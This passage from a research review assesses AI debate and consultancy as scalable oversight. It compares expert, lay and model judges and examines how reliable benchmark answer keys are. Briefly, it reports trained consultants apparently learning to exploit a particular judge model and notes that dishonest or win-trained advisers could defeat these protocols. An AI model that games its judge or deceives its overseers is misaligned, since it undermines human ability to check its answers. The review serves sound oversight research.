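The art task provides more evidence that people can resist misleading advice simply because they distrust the AI. Participants who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse on the 19 trials where it was correct (ρ = −0.42). The association was weaker in dermatology. On the trials with misleading advice, non-experts and professionals were both right about 51% of the time before seeing the advice. Afterwards, accuracy fell by 17 points among the non-experts and 7 among the professionals. The smaller drop favours the professionals, but *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* treats the difference as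 descriptive only, because both the tasks and the participants differed.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experts tended to discount good advice and novices tended to follow bad advice. In one cited study, experienced radiologists who dismissed an AI system's advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. The paper's own "experts" are people who consider themselves knowledgeable, whatever their training.

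Something similar may explain the results of *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where a model's suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the benefit. The specialists may have already known what the model could tell them, or they may have ignored it, and an average gain of zero is consistent with both.

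### Lay readers of medical answers

Most medical studies of lay people record their ratings, not their decisions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked on a website where doctors reply, and had a language model answer them. Four physicians then graded the model's answers. Online participants without medical expertise found the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and said they would probably follow the advice.

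This suggests that lay readers have little ability to detect bad medical advice, but it doesn't give a rejection rate, because rating an answer four out of five for trustworthiness isn't the same as choosing it over an alternative. The "low accuracy" group also included answers that most of the physicians had marked as "maybe" correct, so some may have been only vague or incomplete. The physicians' grades defined which answers were inaccurate, so nobody tested whether physicians would have been misled by the same answers under the same conditions. Presentation did affect experts in the study, who rated AI answers more highly when they didn't know the source.

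*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) could have provided the missing comparison between expert and lay judges. Five physicians and ten lay people read the same answers from three language models to 30 patients' questions, without knowing which model had written each answer. But the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the lay readers rated trustworthiness, clarity and how easy the advice was to act on. If both groups had answered one question in common, such as whether they would accept the answer, the researchers could have compared how often each group accepted the harmful answers.

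*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on medicines, compared 70 answers by physicians with 70 by a chatbot. "Beginner", "advanced" and "expert" evaluators all marked which answers contained factual errors.

| Evaluator | Errors reported in chatbot answers | Errors reported in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

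The expert reported the most errors in the chatbot's answers, but also reported three times as many as the beginner in the physicians' answers. The gap between the chatbot's and the physicians' answers was 39 points for the expert and 40 for the beginner. The expert may have reported more errors because they knew more or because they were stricter. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations, because they count reported errors and the evaluators agreed poorly about where the errors were. Reported chatbot errors also didn't rise steadily with training, since the "advanced" evaluator reported fewer than the beginner.

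### Programmers checking code

Code should be a good subject for directly comparing judges who know more with judges who know less, since a program either returns the right output or doesn't. So far, though, most studies of programmers have addressed other questions. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a coding problem and measured how closely the code they submitted resembled those solutions. Explanatory comments in the code affected how much programmers adopted, regardless of their experience. Fluent explanation may therefore sway skilled readers as well as unskilled ones, but adopting code doesn't necessarily mean accepting a mistake, since a programmer who copies a sound solution has judged it correctly.

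*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted small, realistic bugs in the code that an AI tool wrote for students, to teach them to review and repair such code. The researchers analysed 6,071 follow-up messages and edits. To measure the effect of training, an experiment would also have to give working programmers code with the same bugs and record how often each group accepted them.

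The New York University pilots used only lay judges, and their false arguments were too weak to serve as a benchmark. Researchers designing an experiment on code would also have to decide whether judges may run the program. If they can, a novice may catch an error by running the program that an expert would catch by reading the code, and the experiment would no longer test how well judges understand the code.

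### How large a direct test would need to be

Suppose lay judges are right in 80% of debates on some specialist subject and domain experts in 90%. An experiment that should detect this difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance threshold, needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1)]² / 0.1² ≈ 199

independent judgements in each group. Here 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.85 is the average of the two accuracies. Differences closer to the middle of the scale are harder to detect, and telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 per group.

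"Independent" means one judgement per person. Experts are expensive, so researchers would want each to judge several debates. But some people are consistently better judges than others, so repeated judgements from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If each person judges ten debates and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.1, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group would then need about 380 judgements from 38 people, which is still far easier than recruiting 199 chemists.

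Repeating questions causes a separate problem. Among the judges in Liu's study who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. If both groups judge the same debates, these differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but expertise may still help a great deal on one question and not at all on the next. Detecting a ten-point advantage requires a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the experts' advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation alone gives an experiment with 20 questions a standard error of 3.4 points, however many judges take part. With 100 questions, it falls to 1.5 points.

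Measuring wrong-side rejection in consultancies takes even more judgements, because only the cases with a wrong adviser count. With an adviser who is wrong half the time, each group would need about 400 judgements to yield 199 such cases, before any allowance for repetition. With one who is wrong 12.5% of the time, as in Chanda's study, each group would need about 1,600. The cases with a correct adviser would still be useful for checking whether experts rejected more false answers only because they rejected more answers overall.

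The experimenters would also have to ask both groups for an answer before the first argument, to separate prior knowledge from evaluation of the arguments. If the experts could answer two-thirds of the questions unaided, only a third of their judgements would test whether they can evaluate an argument, and the experimenters would have to collect about 600 judgements to get 199 of these. Harder questions would lower that total, provided that the answer key is still right.

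## Language models as stand-ins for stronger and weaker judges

Many debate experiments use language models instead of humans as judges. Kenton and colleagues tested several protocols on questions from nine tasks with about five million calls to language models, whereas Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of annotators' time to collect human judgements about stories alone. Models are cheaper, and researchers can change a set-up and run it again the same day. Researchers usually have a strong model advise and a weaker one judge, hoping that the gap between them resembles the gap between a future AI system and its human supervisors.

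A weak model is an odd substitute for a lay person, and it doesn't resemble a domain expert either. Trained on chemistry textbooks, it can recite facts most people never learned, but it may lose track of an argument that an attentive teenager could follow. A stronger model usually knows more about every subject and also reasons better, while a chemistry degree mostly adds knowledge of chemistry. Differences between model judges therefore reflect both subject knowledge and general ability, and few results make it possible to separate the two, even roughly.

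### How model judges compare with people

Khan's experiments used both kinds of judge on questions about hidden stories.

| Protocol | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 48% | 60% |
| 50/50 consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

People outscored the model by 12 points in debates and 24 in consultancies. The model scored 54% in consultancies, barely above the 50% it would have scored by believing every consultant. It scored 22 points higher in debates than in consultancies, while people scored only 10 points higher, so anyone who saw only the model's results would overestimate debate's advantage for people.

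The model's tendency to agree with the consultant probably explains much of this. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that before correction, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. This tendency does less harm in debates, where the judge can't agree with both sides. Khan's model judge also became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters.

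Khan and colleagues also gave the same debates to several model judges. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest, was the most accurate at every level of debater skill. Since no judge could see the stories, it was presumably better at weighing arguments and quotations.

Model judges also have weaknesses that make them poor guides to human performance. They tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second, and Kenton and colleagues found this more often in debates than in other protocols. The same team read 12 failed debates judged by the strongest model judge in the study. The debates were about logic puzzles, which involve deciding whether a conclusion follows from a short list of made-up rules. Most people could do this with pencil and paper, but the team traced 11 of the failures to a logical error by the judge, even though the losing adviser had often identified the flaw in the opponent's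 case.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton's team suspected that weak judges were replacing the advisers' better reasoning with their own. They also suspected that ordinary training, which rewards models for answering questions directly, gives them too little practice at judging debates. If so, some of the disappointing results below are due to how developers train models, and people might not show the same weakness.

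### How much replies add

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and sees each adviser respond to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates about hidden QuALITY stories, and another to persuade as a consultant. They also fine-tuned the GPT-4-Turbo judge on human judgements from the two earlier hidden-story experiments, which made it less inclined to agree with everyone.

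| What the judge receives | Accuracy | What is new compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant, right half of the time | 68% | |
| One consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose verdicts are averaged | 72% | Evidence for both answers counts |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% | The judge can compare the arguments |
| A debate | 77% | Advisers can reply, and have trained against an opponent |

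The lighthouse question illustrates the step from the first row to the second. Suppose the consultant for A quotes the line about the oil barrels, and the judge is then 70% sure of A. In a separate session, the consultant for B quotes the line about the match, and the judge is then 90% sure of B. The judge believed both consultants, so one verdict is wrong. But the judge gave B a probability of 30% in the first session and 90% in the second, and the average of 60% favours B, the right answer. Averaging cancels the judge's general tendency to agree with the consultant and leaves the difference in the strength of the evidence.

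Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between consultancy and debate appear before either adviser has replied to the other. The other two could come from the replies or from the advisers' different training. Judges were as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither adviser could reply, as in two-turn debates, so training is the more likely cause.

By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted about 70% less, though this figure is uncertain, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training had no clear effect. Debaters that won more often with the fine-tuned judge also tended to win more often with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51,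 which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge specifically.

The small role of refutation here fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on it. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three across their tasks. When the questions are about a story, two opposing advisers may together quote the decisive passages without ever answering each other. But in a dispute like the solvent example, the objection may never come up unless someone examines that particular argument.

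### GPQA with and without a hidden explanation

In three of Kenton's nine tasks, only the advisers can see a text: QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA. Another five have no hidden text and cover GPQA in its ordinary form, exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The ninth adds images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, was the adviser throughout, and four models served separately as judge.

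Debate beat 50/50 consultancy across these tasks, but that baseline is easy to beat. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, hidden text | Debate against answering alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
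| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the advisers) | Better | Worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

GPQA appears in both columns because Kenton and colleagues used it with and without an expert's explanation of the correct answer. When the advisers had the explanation, the one defending the wrong answer had to argue from a text that contradicted that answer. A judge who knows no chemistry can still notice which side's quotations support its conclusion, so the task becomes close to reading comprehension. Without the explanation, the judge has to decide which of two chemical arguments is sound.

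The significance tests pool all tasks of the same type, so they don't show how much debate helped on either version of GPQA. Every judge did best when it read the hidden text directly, which suggests advisers pass on only part of its contents.

#### When the adviser chooses its side

Advisers who chose their own answer were right 84% of the time on the tasks without a hidden text. In open consultancy, judges found them about equally convincing whether they had chosen correctly or not. Kenton's team compared this with *open debate*, in which one adviser argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent must argue for the other. Judges rejected wrong choices much more often in open debate, but they also rejected more correct ones.

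The two changes do not count equally towards accuracy. If A is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right and R is wrong-side rejection, then

accuracy = 0.84A + 0.16R

Each point lost on A cancels more than five points gained on R. This helps explain why, on tasks without a hidden text, open debate was only about as accurate as open consultancy for the strongest judge and less accurate for the weaker ones. In training, though, approving a wrong answer may do more harm than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

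### A critic that is free to agree

In open debate, an opponent must attack even a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues removed that requirement. In their design, a *proposer* writes a solution and a *critic* decides whether to agree with it. The judge, who sees the same problem as both of them, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compare this design with open consultancy, which has no critic.

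The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from examples and produce the right grid. A program can check both kinds of answer, so the results do not depend on an expert's opinion.

The score is *macro-F1*, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For right and wrong solutions separately,

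F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each kind of solution, right or wrong, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If a proposer is right 60% of the time, a judge who approves everything is 60% accurate but has an F1 of 0.75 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.375.

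| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Macro-F1 gain from debate, in points | Judge checks for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
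| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The range for the third pairing comes from using two sets of instructions for the judge. The last column shows how often, among correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem instead of summarizing what others had said.

A judge's ability to solve the problems does not predict how much it benefits from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but benefited greatly. Elasky's team argue that a pairing succeeds only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't establish how much each one matters.

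In the three successful pairings, judges rejected incorrect solutions 7 to 10 points more often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct solutions about as often. This is a better trade-off than in Kenton's open debates, probably because a critic who finds nothing wrong can agree with the solution. The critic can also give the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails.

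One critique was enough in the successful pairings, where leaving out the later exchanges changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases. On the code problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate. A second consultant did provide most of the benefit in Arnesen's results, but that consultant argued for the opposite answer, whereas this one added more advocacy without checking the proposer's work.

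#### Whether this is debate

One objection is that a critic who may agree is closer to a second examiner than to an opponent. Irving's proposal is supposed to work when one side is determined to win with a falsehood. Nobody in this experiment had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, so the experiment doesn't test whether an honest adviser can beat a skilful liar.

Elasky and colleagues argue that their design makes the comparison fairer because it does not artificially weaken consultancy by assigning the consultant a false answer. They accept that the design is cooperative, and they hope to train models both in this game and in a strictly adversarial one. In the cooperative game, the proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagree, and both would lose if they agreed on a wrong answer. This reply justifies the baseline but does not answer the objection. The results so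 far apply to models that make honest mistakes, and a model that had learned to win might behave differently.

It is also doubtful how much the judges checked. In the strongest code pairing, the judge's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some decline is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, but the researchers concluded that judges were probably repeating the critic's verdict much of the time. Even a judge who writes out many calculations may adopt the critique's conclusion.

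The choice of baseline also matters here. On the added mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the solution without any arguments. Debate therefore only undid the harm from one-sided advocacy. By contrast, debate beat reading the solution alone by 15 to 19 points in the three original successes.

### Advisers who can change their minds

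In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the advisers to settle the dispute between themselves. In *disagreement resolution*, the advisers look for the claim their disagreement depends on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a final answer.

The test used specialist questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions on more than a hundred subjects). The researchers kept 620 cases in which two models independently gave different answers and exactly one was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table averages the results over both pairs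 and both judges.

| Questions | Judge alone | Two consultants read together | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| All | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points, but debate's 49.2% accuracy was no better than chance. One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Reducing the options to two would have been enough to produce the 30 points that debate appears to have added to the judge's unaided accuracy.

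The 62.1% for disagreement resolution barely measures judging either. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607. So the result depends almost entirely on whether the advisers agreed on the correct answer. They often did on GPQA, where their discussion beat the stronger adviser alone by 8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude often persuaded each other to accept the wrong answer, and disagreement resolution scored only about 38%. With two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, the same judges scored about 57%. Overall, always following the stronger adviser would have been slightly better than any of the protocols, although a supervisor might not know which adviser is stronger.

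The study assumes that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and Jiang's group acknowledge that dishonest models could defeat both protocols. A judge who accepts nearly every answer the advisers agree on offers no protection when both make the same mistake.

#### Equal ignorance, different judgement

The GPQA results also roughly separate knowledge from skill in judging arguments. On their own, both judges scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing among four options would give, so neither knew the answers to these disputed questions. In debates, GPT-4o-mini was right 64% of the time with one pair of advisers and 69% with the other, while Gemma-3-4B scored 50% and 47%. Judges who know equally little can evidently learn different amounts from the same kind of exchange, which fits Irving and Askell's suggestion that judging ability is distinct from knowledge of a field.

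The pattern did not hold on Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemma did better in debates than GPT-4o-mini, although both scored below 50%. Some of these arguments may have been too hard for either judge to follow, in which case skill at reading them would have helped little.

### What a judge who knows more could gain

A more capable judge needs advice less but can use it better. Both effects appear in Kenton's tasks without a hidden text. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as its advisers, also did worse with debate. Jiang's comparison of judges only partly fits this pattern. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the weakest judges did 6 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate,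 probably because they could use the conflicting arguments better.

A human expert has less to gain from a critic's advice than a lay judge does. In an invented example, a critic correctly classifies 85% of proposed answers to chemistry questions. A lay judge who is right 55% of the time alone would gain 30 points by copying the critic. A chemist who is right 80% of the time would gain 5, and one who is right 90% of the time would lose 5. The better chemist can gain only by knowing when to follow the critic and when to overrule it. If the chemist and the critic make independent errors, the critic is right on 85% of the questions the chemist gets wrong. Those questions are 10% of the total, so even perfect use of the advice would add no more than 8.5 points. Under the same assumption, the limit for the lay judge is about 38 points.

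This suggests that debate should raise a domain expert's average accuracy less than a lay judge's, provided the lay judge can follow the arguments. An expert who scores high without advice has little room to improve, so a smaller gain doesn't mean that the expert is more easily misled. The expert could still reject far more false arguments than the lay judge. This reasoning doesn't apply to hidden stories, where neither judge starts with an advantage.

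Model judges may exaggerate how quickly the benefit shrinks. In all five of Elasky's pairings, the judge and critic came from the same developer and probably share many blind spots, so the critic may miss the same errors as the judge. A chemist with years of laboratory experience is likely to make different mistakes from a language model, so each has a better chance of correcting the other. Jiang and colleagues prove that consultation can be guaranteed to help only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge, but they rank everyone on a single scale of capability. Which of a chemist and a language model is more capable may vary between questions in the same exam.

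## How often expert validators disagree or err

Measurements of judge accuracy are only as reliable as the answer key. Anyone with enough time to read can check the key for a question about a short story, but the key for a question about organic chemistry is one specialist's answer, and researchers can only check it by asking other specialists, who often reach a different one. This matters for any comparison of expert and lay judges, because an expert who sees that the key is wrong and answers correctly is marked wrong.

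### What GPQA's validators got right

Each GPQA question went to two expert validators from the question writer's field and three skilled non-experts from other fields. David Rein, the GPQA paper's first author, explained how to read the results in an NYU post, *Can good benchmarks contain mistakes?* (2024). On the full question set, before filtering, the experts' answers matched the key 65% of the time. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent more than half an hour on the average question. According to the GPQA paper, they were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

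If people guess whenever they don't know an answer, these scores mean that the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts found about 12%. The difference comes from training, since both groups saw the same question and neither had a hidden text. The validators answered without hearing anyone argue for a wrong answer, so the figures don't measure how well they judge advisers.

When an expert validator's answer differs from the answer key, the validator may have made a mistake even if the question is sound. The developers read all the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the validator had acknowledged or described their own mistake. Out of every 100 expert answers, 65 matched the key, about nine differed because of such a mistake, and 26 differed with no mistake acknowledged. Researchers often quote a figure of 74%, which counts the nine as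 agreement.

Rein treats the remaining 26% as the largest share of the complete set that could be faulty. This is a reasonable working figure, but the true share could be higher because a validator can also agree with a wrong answer key. The correction from 65% to 74% could also be too generous. Validators who learn that their answer differs from the official one may concede too quickly, as the physicians in Chanda's study did when they gave up correct answers after a model contradicted them.

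### Slips, disputes and wrong keys

The 26 unexplained mismatches probably have several causes, which affect a debate experiment differently.

Some validators will have made a mistake, or lacked a particular piece of knowledge, without realizing it. In these cases the question and the answer key are sound, and a more careful expert would agree with them. Rein points out that even specialists in the same subfield can know different things. In his rough cost estimate, he also allows only 15 minutes for an expert validation, less than half the time the non-experts took.

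In a real dispute, competent people still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe one about Lojban in *FindTheFlaws*. A reviewer with four years in the Lojban community objected to 18 of 48 grammar questions because both offered answers broke a rule of sentence construction. The second reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking this kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. This reviewer considered the official answers clearly better than the alternatives. More checking would not settle such a question, and an adviser assigned to the "wrong" side may be defending a reasonable view.

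Finally, the answer key may be wrong. In that case, the adviser arguing against it is the honest one, but a judge who sides with that adviser is marked as deceived.

A question can contain errors and still have a usable answer key. One GPQA question on quantum computing attributes a set of operators to a quantum state instead of to the process that acts on it, and gets one coefficient wrong. The first validator liked the question and said they had made a careless mistake. The second noticed the wording, but the developers revised each question only once, after the first validation, so the error stayed. A physicist who later contacted Rein could still tell that the official answer was right.

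### How reliable the Diamond questions are

Diamond has 198 questions. To be included, a question needed correct answers from both expert validators, or from one of them if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to have answered it incorrectly.

Requiring the writer and two validators to agree removes most faulty questions, but not those on which all three make the same mistake. Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of GPQA Diamond questions are sound. He guessed that the share is near the top of that range, but had no measurement to support this.

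A simple calculation shows what the guess depends on. Suppose 20% of the original questions have a wrong key, and a validator matches a wrong key a quarter of the time, as they would by guessing. To reach 65% overall, each validator must be right on 75% of the sound questions. Both validators then match the key on 56% of the sound questions and 6% of the faulty ones, so about 3% of the questions that pass are faulty. If the wrong keys reflect common misconceptions and validators match them half of the time, the share rises to about 12%. (This treats the two validators as independent and ignores the allowance for a demonstrable mistake.)

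Recchia and colleagues hired 20 specialists, 17 of whom had completed a PhD in a relevant field, to review every Diamond question along with a step-by-step version of its official solution. They marked seven questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question's author. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had also expressed doubt.

The true share of faulty questions could be higher, because the specialists started from a worked solution instead of answering unaided, and it is easier to accept an explanation that looks right than to produce it independently. But a specialist who disagrees with a question's author may be mistaken, so some of the seven answer keys could be correct.

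The same specialists had to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer to each question. Recchia and colleagues changed the answer options in 19 cases, most often because a specialist could not write an adequate deceptive argument for the existing ones. Debates that use Diamond will probably include a few questions on which the dishonest adviser has almost no plausible argument to make, as in the code pilots, even though the questions are hard.

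### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2,500-question benchmark of the same name, which Jiang's group also used in their debates. Contributors competed for a share of $500,000 and could submit only questions that leading language models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the submissions, but did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review, which is enough time to notice an unclear question but rarely enough to solve a graduate-level problem.

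After the release of Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI systems for scientific research, examined the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It reported that 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points) conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and published a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's organizers then had several specialists review a similar group of questions and put the figure at about 18%.

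| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers, general | 300 from all subjects | Experts disagreed, after a chance for the author to reply | 15.4% |
| Organizers, targeted | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers considered it, and the author could reply | About 18% |
| Organizers, same targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer disagreed | 25% |
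| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | The answer conflicted with published research | 29% |

The third row accounts for much of the difference between the organizers' estimate and FutureHouse's. When Phan and colleagues counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, a method they considered close to FutureHouse's, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. The remaining gap of four percentage points is barely larger than the margin of error FutureHouse gave for its estimate.

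A weakness of counting every objection is that the result depends on the number of reviewers. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of sound questions, three reviewers will together flag about 14% of them, and five will flag about 23%. Phan and colleagues give examples of objections that did not hold up. In several, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed.

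They also defend some answers that appear to conflict with the literature. Contributors based some questions on their own laboratory work, which a reviewer can't look up. In some multiple-choice questions, the official answer is only meant to be the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will object. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the only evidence for an answer is one contributor's unpublished experience, nobody else can tell whether it reflects unusual knowledge or a mistake.

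The 18% could also be too low because the question writers took part in the discussion and had prizes and co-authorship of the paper to protect. A writer who knows the subject best can also be the hardest person to convince of an error. FutureHouse's standard avoids this problem but relies on the published literature being correct.

The general audit's figure of 15.4% is also uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction from sampling error alone, because the audit covered 300 questions. It therefore doesn't establish that chemistry and biology are worse than other subjects. The figure also comes from the second of two rounds. The organizers had used the first to identify common kinds of imprecise question, and had revised or removed similar ones before drawing a new sample.

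An unknown part of each percentage reflects real disputes rather than wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues call theirs a disagreement rate, and FutureHouse's category includes misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. But even the lowest percentage is more than four times the share of Diamond questions that specialists marked as unreliable, so a debate result from Humanity's Last Exam deserves more doubt than the same result from Diamond.

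Jiang's selection of cases may have made this worse, because a wrong answer key can easily make exactly one of two disagreeing models seem right. This happens when one model finds the true answer and the other makes the same mistake as the author.

### Agreeing that an argument is wrong, but not why

Besides choosing an answer, a judge in a debate has to decide whether a particular flaw an adviser points to is real. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to help test this. It contains questions with long solutions or arguments, some sound and some flawed, and specialists' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones.

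Specialists checked each sentence of language models' arguments on law, surgery and Lojban, and marked any that were illogical, untrue or misleading. Two reviewers agreed on 84% of the Lojban sentences and 80% of the surgery sentences. Agreement on law was also 80%, but under a looser rule. Three reviewers checked each legal sentence, and the researchers counted them as agreeing that it was flawed if two of the three objected.

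Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For surgery, κ was 0.577, which implies that reviewers would have agreed on about 52% of sentences if they had marked them at random at their usual rates. Their actual agreement was 27 percentage points higher, out of a possible 48. Pairs of lawyers had a lower κ, at 0.51 to 0.53.

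The more sentences an argument has, the more likely two specialists are to disagree on at least one. The surgical arguments average about 11 sentences. If disagreements fell independently on each sentence, two specialists would agree on every sentence in only about 9% of arguments. Disagreements probably cluster in the weaker arguments, so full agreement should be more common than that, but still far below the 80% rate for single sentences.

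Recchia and colleagues asked three more clinicians to review 168 sentences about surgery on which two specialists had agreed. The majority vote of the three differed from the specialists' judgment in 9% of cases.

The next table shows whether experts given flawed material recognized that it was flawed, and whether they described the same error as the specialists who originally annotated it. The surgery row uses a majority vote of three clinicians.

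| Flawed material | Recognized as flawed | Same error described |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 90% | 85% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 92% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for bad reasons | Not measured | 26% |

The gap between the columns is wide for law and code. Programmers were 98% accurate at judging whether a program worked, but they often disagreed about what was wrong with a faulty argument about it. They disagreed most when the argument reached the right conclusion. Perhaps readers check the reasoning less carefully once they accept the conclusion, the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about.

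The right-hand column may understate agreement, because a language model classified whether two descriptions referred to the same error and could have labeled different wordings of one error as different errors. An argument can also contain several errors, so two experts who describe different ones may both be right.

Recchia and colleagues report 74% agreement on where the first error occurs in flawed GPQA solutions. The agreement is between the people who prepared the solutions and a language model that saw both the correct and the flawed versions, not between experts. For a set of mostly mathematical questions, agreement was 93%. Errors in mathematics seem to be easier to locate than errors in a chain of scientific reasoning.

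Debate theory relies on the dispute narrowing to one step that a judge can check. If specialists disagree about which step that is, an honest adviser may attack a real flaw that the expert judge considers minor, while the judge waits for someone to raise a different one. A study that records only the judge's final choice would miss this, and would also give full credit to a judge who rejected a false argument because of a mistaken objection.

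### Clinicians judging wrong medical answers

*FindTheFlaws* also tests how domain experts assess wrong answers in their own profession. Recchia and colleagues selected 319 five-option medical exam questions from MedQA so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly, according to the answer key. Two clinicians considered each question. They could read GPT-4's long answer and search online, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

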